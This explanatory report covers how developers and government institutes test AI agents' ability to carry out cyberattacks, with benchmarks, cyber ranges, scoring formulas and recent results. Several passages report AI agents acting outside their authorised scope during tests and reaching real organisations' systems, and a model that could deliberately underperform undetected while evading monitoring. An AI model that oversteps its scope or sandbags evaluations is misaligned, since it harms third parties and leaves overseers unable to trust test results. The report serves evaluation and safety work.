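# Testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the risks of testing and of defensive access

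## What does it mean to test an AI model's ability to attack computer systems?

AI developers and government institutes measure how well new AI models can break into computer systems. They build practice targets, have a model attack them and count how often it gets in. The method comes from computer security, where people have long trained on staged break-ins. It is now a routine step before releasing a powerful model, and the results help developers decide who can use the model and with what restrictions.

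The system being tested is usually an agent, which is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps by itself. An agent can run a command, read the output and use it to choose the next command. This is much closer to what a human intruder does than a chatbot answering a question about hacking, which only produces text.

### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a tester sets up a server for a fictional bakery's online shop and hides a line of text, "FLAG{sourdough}", in the baker's private account. That line is the flag, and a security puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a flag is called a capture-the-flag task, or CTF.

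The tester planted one flaw in the shop. Customers should see only their own orders, but the order page never checks who is asking. A flaw that lets someone misuse a system is a vulnerability. A working way to use it is an exploit, which here is a few lines of code that fetch the baker's page. Unlike the planted flaw, a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet. Finding a zero-day in real software is a far harder test than finding the flaw in the bakery's shop.

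The shop runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its contents away from other systems. The model normally runs on its developer's machines, outside the sandbox, but the agent acts inside it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute the actions a model chooses. Some sandboxes have no internet connection, while others have a limited or open one, depending on what the tester wants to measure.

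UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a free testing framework called Inspect, which divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the prompt and the right answer. In the bakery test, the prompt describes the task as capture-the-flag and gives the shop's address and the format of the flag. It also sets the scope, meaning the systems the agent is authorized to act on, which here includes only the shop's server.

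The solver is whatever turns the prompt into an answer, in this case the agent. It repeatedly reasons about what to try, calls a tool and observes the result. It might browse the shop, place an order as an ordinary customer, notice that the order page performs no check, write the exploit, read the flag and submit it. In UK AISI's worked example of a CTF, the agent gets a command line and Python, and is limited to 30 messages and three attempts at an answer.

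The scorer then checks whether the agent's submission contains the flag. A single attempt by an agent at a task is called a run. Testers repeat the task because a model rarely does the same thing twice. If the agent finds the flag in seven out of ten runs, it scores 70% on the bakery task.

A scorer this simple doesn't check how the agent got the flag. This is partly deliberate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's CTFs as open-ended, with no prescribed method, since real intruders don't have one either. But an agent that left the bakery's server and found a copy of the flag on another machine would earn the same point as one that stayed within scope.

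### Dual use

Finding the flaw takes the same work whether the agent's discovery goes to the bakery's programmer, who can fix it by adding one check, or to a thief, who can use it to read every customer's address. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this use of language models inherently dual-use in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Writing the exploit is also largely dual-use, because defenders often want a working one to prove that a flaw deserves urgent attention and to confirm that the repair holds. A high score on the bakery task is therefore evidence of a skill that is useful for both attack and defense.

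Whether the outcome is good or bad depends largely on whether defenders or attackers find a vulnerability first. One of the danger thresholds in Meta's safety framework, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, is a model that can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". On that definition, the danger depends on the defenders' speed as well as the model's ability, so a test score that is alarming one year could be tolerable the next if defenders get faster.

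Dual use also makes misuse hard to block. The request "Check this order page for flaws" reads the same whether it comes from the shop's owner or an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum considers malicious intent very difficult to detect in security work. Whether to block a request often depends on who is asking, what kind of target is involved, and whether the answer would get them past a step that normally slows attackers. One response is trusted access, under which a developer gives vetted defenders or researchers a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

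### Safeguards around a model, alignment training inside it

A public chatbot that does not carry out a cyberattack when asked may be unable to do it or may be refusing, and anyone reading a test result needs to know which.

Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account checks that a developer places around a deployed model to block misuse. The typical filter is a classifier, a separate program (often also a language model) that reads requests and answers and stops those it rates as harmful. Account monitoring covers a longer period, so it can catch a user who spends an hour asking about increasingly specific attack techniques, even if each question looks innocent on its own.

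Alignment training changes the model itself so that it behaves as its developer intends, which includes refusing harmful requests. Developers usually train the model first to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward it for better answers over worse ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training modifies surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability unchanged, so a model that refuses to attack the bakery may still know how to do it. Further training on harmful material or a cleverly built prompt can undo the safety training.

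Capability tests usually remove the safeguards and keep some or all of the alignment training. With a classifier switched on, a score of zero is ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the skill or the filter may have stopped it. The practice is much the same everywhere:

- In the runs behind its 2026 incident report, Anthropic left out the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models but kept the models' own safety training. In some other tests it uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well.
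- OpenAI estimates a model's maximum ability by testing without the classifiers it uses in production.
- UK AISI, in its *Incident Report* (2026), explains that as a trusted testing partner it can disable developers' filters, and that it does so to see what a model can do at its best.

Developers also test models with safeguards on to check whether the safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum lists three common times to test: before any safety measures are added, after safeguards are in place, and as close to release as possible, to catch anything that late training has changed.

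An agent in a capability test therefore has fewer restraints than the public version, and it has explicit instructions to attack something. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only with proper containment. The sandbox has to prevent the harm that the missing safeguards would otherwise prevent.

Anyone can run and change an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, are public. The developer's filters are not part of the parameters, so a test without filters examines the model in much the same form an attacker would have. Alignment training does change the parameters, so its effects remain after release, but they may offer little protection. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its parameters. CAISI (2026) reported that the model's safeguards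 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks in the tests.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test a new model before release because nobody yet knows what it can do, and they need to know this to choose its safeguards. If an ability is discovered only after release, everyone with access to the model can already use it.

The Frontier Model Forum found its members' safety frameworks converging on whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and on whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish with no human involved. The first is a question of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. Testing an agent alone with the bakery gives direct evidence about autonomous attack but only indirect evidence about uplift. Measuring uplift directly takes a trial comparing people who have the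 model with people who do not.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. They also hire contractors, partly because outsiders can supply more varied scenarios than one company could build. One contractor, the security firm Irregular, works for several leading AI companies. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a typical job involves at least thousands of simulated runs, usually within 48 to 72 hours, on the model awaiting release and at least one older model for comparison. Its harder scenarios test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many stages.

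Governments also test AI models. UK AISI has tested them since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It uses both single puzzles and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack.

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published tests of models carry the older name. According to NIST's page for the renamed center, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyberattack. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind,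 Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

The American center is poorly placed to do its work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At the time, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want its findings kept separate from politics. By early December, NIST was again listing new documents from the center, including practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation and a draft guide to measuring uplift. These documents offer useful guidance on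 testing, but outsiders can't learn from them how any particular model performed.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently it has also looked at whether they might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. It publishes evaluations of new models, some in partnership with the developers, and investigates incidents.

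These outside testers are only partly independent of the developers. Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests, and a government institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without its filters.

### Three routes to harm

**A person misuses the model.** Someone with access asks for help with an attack and gets it. Most safety frameworks address this danger, and safeguards exist to stop it. The frameworks concentrate on attackers with little skill, who might use a model to do what they could not do alone. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage.

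**The model acts outside its scope during a test.** Without anyone intending harm, the agent in the bakery task might get stuck on the practice server, find an open route to the internet and start attacking a real shop. Models under test reached real organisations' systems in 2026, in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. After agents in its own tests had targeted real people and projects online, UK AISI warned that capable agents in research settings can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models. Holding back a release can't prevent this harm, because it happens before release. Protection has to come from the sandbox, monitoring, clear instructions about scope and whatever alignment training the tested version still has.

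**The model or its findings leak.** Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers and train away its refusals, much as they could with an open-weight model. OpenAI's responses to the July incident included tighter control over access to its models' parameters. Test records can also leak. If an agent discovers a zero-day in widely used software during a test, the record of that flaw is worth stealing until a fix reaches users. Records of a test that went wrong can be sensitive too. Anthropic initially held back most of the transcripts from its 2026 incidents to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

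## How are single attack skills tested and scored?

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many models attempt under the same rules. A score's meaning depends mostly on what the testers count as success. Some testers require an agent only to find a hidden flag, as in the bakery task, or to make a program crash. Others require it to take control of software that billions of people use. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on one exploit-building benchmark and 42% on another.

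### Capture-the-flag puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the best-known public set of CTF tasks, contains 40 puzzles from four recent competitions for professionals. The puzzles cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code).

Zhang and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best agents, working without hints, solved no puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. A typical expert would probably need longer than the recorded times, because each comes from the fastest of many teams.

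Counting only flags misses partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues also split each puzzle into smaller questions. In the bakery task, one question might be "Which page fails to check who is asking?" An agent that answers four of five questions scores 0.8 on this measure.

Cybench no longer distinguishes between the leading models. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that both Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the 35 tasks Anthropic ran. UK AISI has harder tasks. On its expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

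### Reproducing a known vulnerability

In another type of test, the agent works on a known vulnerability in real software. The largest such benchmark in wide use is CyberGym, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. An agent succeeds on CyberGym mainly by writing an input that reproduces the flaw and crashes the program (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). Such a crash usually only stops the program, which is far short of breaking in.

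CVE-Bench has 40 tasks based on known flaws in web applications and is named after CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It demands more than CyberGym because the agent has to exploit the flaw. Lee and Brumley cite a best success rate of 13% from the original study.

Both benchmarks are nearing the end of their usefulness. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench, along with its own internal CTF set, and Anthropic has retired CyberGym, though the top CyberGym scores were still well short of 100%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores are within four points of each other, so they are little help in judging which model is the most dangerous. The research group Epoch AI found that nearly saturated tests like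 these had made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

### Building a working exploit

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026, it found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough to measure the model, but two appeared the following month.

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the official fix, so it is in a similar position to an attacker who studies a published patch to target people who haven't installed it. V8's normal defenses stay on.

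Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 milestones in five tiers. In the first three tiers, the agent has to run the faulty code, then trigger the flaw, then gain limited control inside the engine. In the last two, it has to get past the engine's internal barrier to the rest of the program's memory, then run code of its choice. A program checks each milestone using new random values each time, so an agent can't pass by printing the expected answer or reusing a memory address that worked once.

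The tiers show where each model gets stuck. Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, ran the faulty code for all 41 flaws, triggered 24 and gained limited control with 12, but never got past the internal barrier. None of the eight public models reached the last milestone in the main setup, but Mythos Preview reached it on 18 flaws.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into unauthorized code execution, which it proves by retrieving a flag. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

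The judge rejects many successful break-ins. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but got credit for 120, and Mythos Preview captured 226 but got credit for 157. In most of the rejected runs, the agent got in through a different flaw, often one nearby that it noticed while studying the assigned flaw. Excluding these runs makes sense for comparing models on a fixed task, but when judging danger, an agent that finds its own way in is at least as worrying as one that uses the flaw it was given.

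ExploitGym's main results also come from tests on software with several standard defenses switched off. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with the defenses on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of the 157 it had solved before, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

### The newest scores

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Most of the scores below come from two cards published in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Both companies released newer models in November, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best current models may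 well score higher.

| Test | What counts as success | Result | Reported by | Near its ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Retrieving the flag | Mythos Preview: 100% of 35 tasks | *Section 3* | Yes |
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | Machine Heart | Yes |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering a program, with six objectives to meet | Astra: 99.2%, best of four runs | OpenAI | Yes |
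| Firefox 147 | Exploiting the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer defenses | Mythos 5.1: 245 of 250 runs | Anthropic | Yes |
| ExploitBench | Milestones up to running the attacker's code | Astra: 100%, best of five runs | OpenAI | Yes |
| ExploitBench | Running the attacker's code | Mythos 5.1: 222 of 410 runs | Anthropic | No |
| ExploitGym | Running code through the intended flaw | Astra: 42.4% | Android Central | No |
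| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting software like that in OpenAI's own systems | Astra: 10 of 22 targets | OpenAI | No |
| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Astra: 86 of 226 challenges | OpenAI | No |

The two ExploitBench results are closer than they look because they are scored differently. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five runs succeeds, while Mythos 5.1's 222 out of 410 (54%) is a count of successful single runs. If Mythos 5.1 had a 54% chance of success on every flaw and the runs were independent, at least one of five runs would succeed 98% of the time.

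The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and OpenAI warns that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities may also have inflated its score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

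Memorization may explain only part of the drop from 100% to 39%. OpenAI describes the results on the newer set as rates of full code execution, which would give no credit for partial progress, and the newer flaws may also be harder. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have memorized. Memorization doesn't explain the SRE-Bench result either, since that benchmark uses privately written programs.

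A smaller concern is that in Anthropic's ExploitGym runs, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and the one based on Claude made two mistakes, both in the agent's favor.

Models reach high scores most easily on tests of isolated skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found only small differences between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short single-skill challenges, because both models did well on many of them. The gap was much wider on long, multi-stage scenarios, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

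### One success in many attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs (p = 0.3) has about a 3% chance of failing all ten of ten runs (k = 10), so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even an agent with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success after about 300 runs. Testers often call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, so SRE-Bench's best-of-four score is a pass@4.

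Repeated attempts can cost much less than the reward for a working exploit. An ExploitBench run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so ten runs would cost about $2,000. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the flaws in the benchmark.

The formula also shows that a few failures are weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task. An agent that succeeds on 26% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each ExploitGym task and noted that more attempts could raise the scores.

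Real attempts are not fully independent, though, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every run. The formula therefore usually gives too high a figure. If an agent always solves the same three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven, its average success rate is 30%, and after ten runs at each task it has still solved only 30% of them. Some tasks may even be impossible, since Wang and colleagues don't have a solution for every flaw in ExploitGym.

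The ExploitBench results fall between these extremes. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three, which is a success rate of roughly 29% over all 41 flaws. If each run had an independent 29% chance of success on every flaw, three runs would have exploited about 26 flaws at least once, well above the actual 18.

Attempts on a real system can also affect each other, because the target isn't reset after each failure as it is in testing. A failed attempt may crash the service or alert its owner, making the next one harder. Switching models can help more than rerunning the same one, because different models fail on different tasks. In the two-hour ExploitGym runs, GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks that no other model did, even though Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall.

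### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Scores on different benchmarks don't share a scale, and no score can rise above 100%. A time horizon avoids both problems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a four-hour horizon may therefore finish in minutes a task that takes an expert four hours.

To calculate a horizon, testers time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time, and then have the model attempt all the tasks. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. The testers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 towards 0, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight. The curve is:

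P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of h hours, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Take an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The formula then requires b(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be almost two halvings shorter than four hours, which is about one hour. The curve gives these chances of success:

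| Expert time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The same agent has a horizon of four hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%, so quoting a horizon without its success rate could easily mislead readers. An attacker who can retry may care more about the agent's 33% chance of completing an eight-hour task than about either horizon.

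UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. For the later estimate, each agent could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes) per task. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the later one.

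Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. UK AISI says it is unclear whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too easy to tell. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When a model rarely fails, a curve fitted to its results can't show how long tasks must be before it starts to fail.

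The human times are also approximate. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, with only a few timings for the longest six. But the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model. Leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that time horizons in the study have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, or about 4.3-fold growth a year at the recent rate. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with a limit of two million tokens. This horizon can't be compared with UK AISI's 80% horizons,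 but the growth rates can, because horizons at different success rates grow at the same rate as long as the curve's steepness stays the same. UK AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80%.

For software tasks in general, UK AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4.2 months from METR's data. Three groups have thus found recent doubling times between four and six months. They use much the same method and test many of the same companies' models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements. Even so, a much slower pace, such as one doubling a year, is hard to defend for tasks of this kind.

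### Why a score can come out too low

UK AISI knowingly uses a token limit that understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. In its tests on simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that results would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models.

In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, according to the online summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. Part of the gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because the researchers reran only the failures.

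Time limits have a similar effect, and they hold back strong models most. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the six-hour limit ran out. A short test can therefore make two models look closer than they are. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz describes this pattern in two later models. Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six. A time limit also lowers the score of a model whose developer's servers are slow that day, so Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool.

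Scores also depend on a model's tools and instructions, and the same help can raise one model's score and lower another's. Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going and to submit partial work. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of V8 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. GPT-5.5 ran the attacker's code on only one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Using that tool also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

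GPT-5.5 solved 13% of all ExploitGym tasks in tests by Wang and colleagues, but OpenAI reported 26%, according to Machine Heart. Both results are for a model with the same name, so the test setup probably explains much of the difference.

A flawed scoring program can also make scores too low. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, and that this artificially capped scores. OpenAI used another AI agent for that step instead and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

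Refusals and filters can reduce a score to zero. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any ExploitGym run, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times in the main tests by Wang and colleagues, which ran with such filters off. Giving up early can look much the same in the final score. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable, and it solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15.

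Filters can also cause a tester to measure the wrong model. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the same parameters and stricter safeguards. When those safeguards flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this happened consistently in its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested only the public version would learn very little about what Mythos 5.1 can do.

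A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests undetected. This finding comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra held back in its cyber tests. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic ranks the model among its most capable at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

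## How do simulated networks test a whole attack?

An intruder who breaks into a company's website usually hasn't reached its valuable data, which sits on other machines behind other passwords. Getting to it can take days, with each step depending on what the intruder found in earlier ones. Unlike a test of a single skill, a simulated network, called a cyber range, can show whether an AI agent can sustain such an attack.

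### Building and scoring a range

Suppose the bakery has grown into a company with a head office. Testers simulate its network by setting up the shop's web server, some office computers and a payroll database. Each machine on the network is called a host, and it runs services, which are programs that answer requests over the network, such as a website or a login system. The testers decide which hosts can reach one another, which have flaws and which are decoys that lead nowhere.

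The testers also choose the agent's starting access. The agent might begin outside the company, seeing only the public website, or inside, with a connection to the office network. Starting inside makes the test easier, because the agent skips the initial break-in. The testers then set a goal, such as copying the payroll, and a budget, often a number of tokens. The run ends when the budget is used up.

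In many ranges, testers build in a route to the goal and divide it into ordered steps. The bakery's route might have six steps: find the web server, break into it, find a password there, log in to an office computer, reach the payroll database and copy it. Testers then report the average number of steps completed and the share of runs that reach the end. If four runs complete six, three, three and two steps, the agent averages 3.5 steps and completes the attack in 25% of runs. The average is useful for comparing weak agents that never finish. Full completions better indicate danger, since an intruder who stops at step five hasn't copied the payroll data.

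Small gains in reliability can greatly increase full completions. If an agent has the same chance q of getting through each step before its budget runs out, its chance of completing all n steps is qⁿ. For a 32-step attack:

| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows how two agents with similar scores on single skills can perform very differently on a whole attack.

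### Seven models on two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges from UK AISI. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, in which the agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over fully. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a plant.

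TechInformed describes what appears to be The Last Ones as a network of about 20 hosts with largely sequential checkpoints. The agent first scouts the network and breaks into a web application. It then steals credentials, moves between machines, tampers with the company's process for building software, and finally takes data out. Later checkpoints need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

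With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run by any of the seven models, with a larger token budget, completed 22 steps.

The agent in that run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but only about 43% of the work, measured by the time a human expert would need. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that an expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 for the steps the agent completed. The last 10 steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 for the first 22. These times are approximate, and UK AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

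On Cooling Tower, the most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

### How results grow with the token budget

Folkerts and colleagues also varied the number of tokens an agent could use. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

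Opus 4.6 comes close to that maximum. It averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold increase added about six steps. A log-linear curve through those two results is:

S ≈ 9.8 + 6 log₁₀(T / 10)

S is the average number of steps completed, and T is the budget in millions of tokens. Doubling the budget adds about 1.8 steps (6 × log₁₀ 2), and each additional step requires multiplying the budget by about 1.5.

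Increasing the token budget is a very easy way to improve an attack, because the person running the agent needs only money and no technical skill. At a fixed 10 million tokens, 18 months of progress in models added about eight completed steps, so the tenfold budget increase helped about as much as a year of that progress.

Opus 4.6 still could not have reached the end at any ordinary price just by using more tokens. On this curve, averaging 32 steps would take about 50 billion tokens, 500 times the largest budget in the study. The true figure is probably higher because the later steps are harder. A better model achieved the first full completions.

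### The first complete attacks

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across its ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. When it failed, it typically stopped only a little further along than Opus 4.6. The larger difference was that it sometimes got through the hard stretch and completed the attack.

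Within weeks, GPT-5.5 also completed the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). UK AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, Digital Watch reported. Neither model completed Cooling Tower at that point. Both got stuck in the ordinary office computers between the intruder and the industrial equipment, according to The Decoder, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they could attack the equipment itself.

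Later the same spring, the AI Security Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the version Anthropic released to a limited group of users in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the early version, which those users never had. A developer can keep improving a model after testers receive their copy, so a test before release can understate the released model's ability.

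Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the early results don't show that Mythos Preview is stronger than GPT-5.5. Even the rise from three completions to six could be luck. The completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

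By July the range was becoming too easy. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to TechInformed.

### Zero Energy

In April, the AI Security Institute warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. With input from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, the institute then developed several harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it published results from the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

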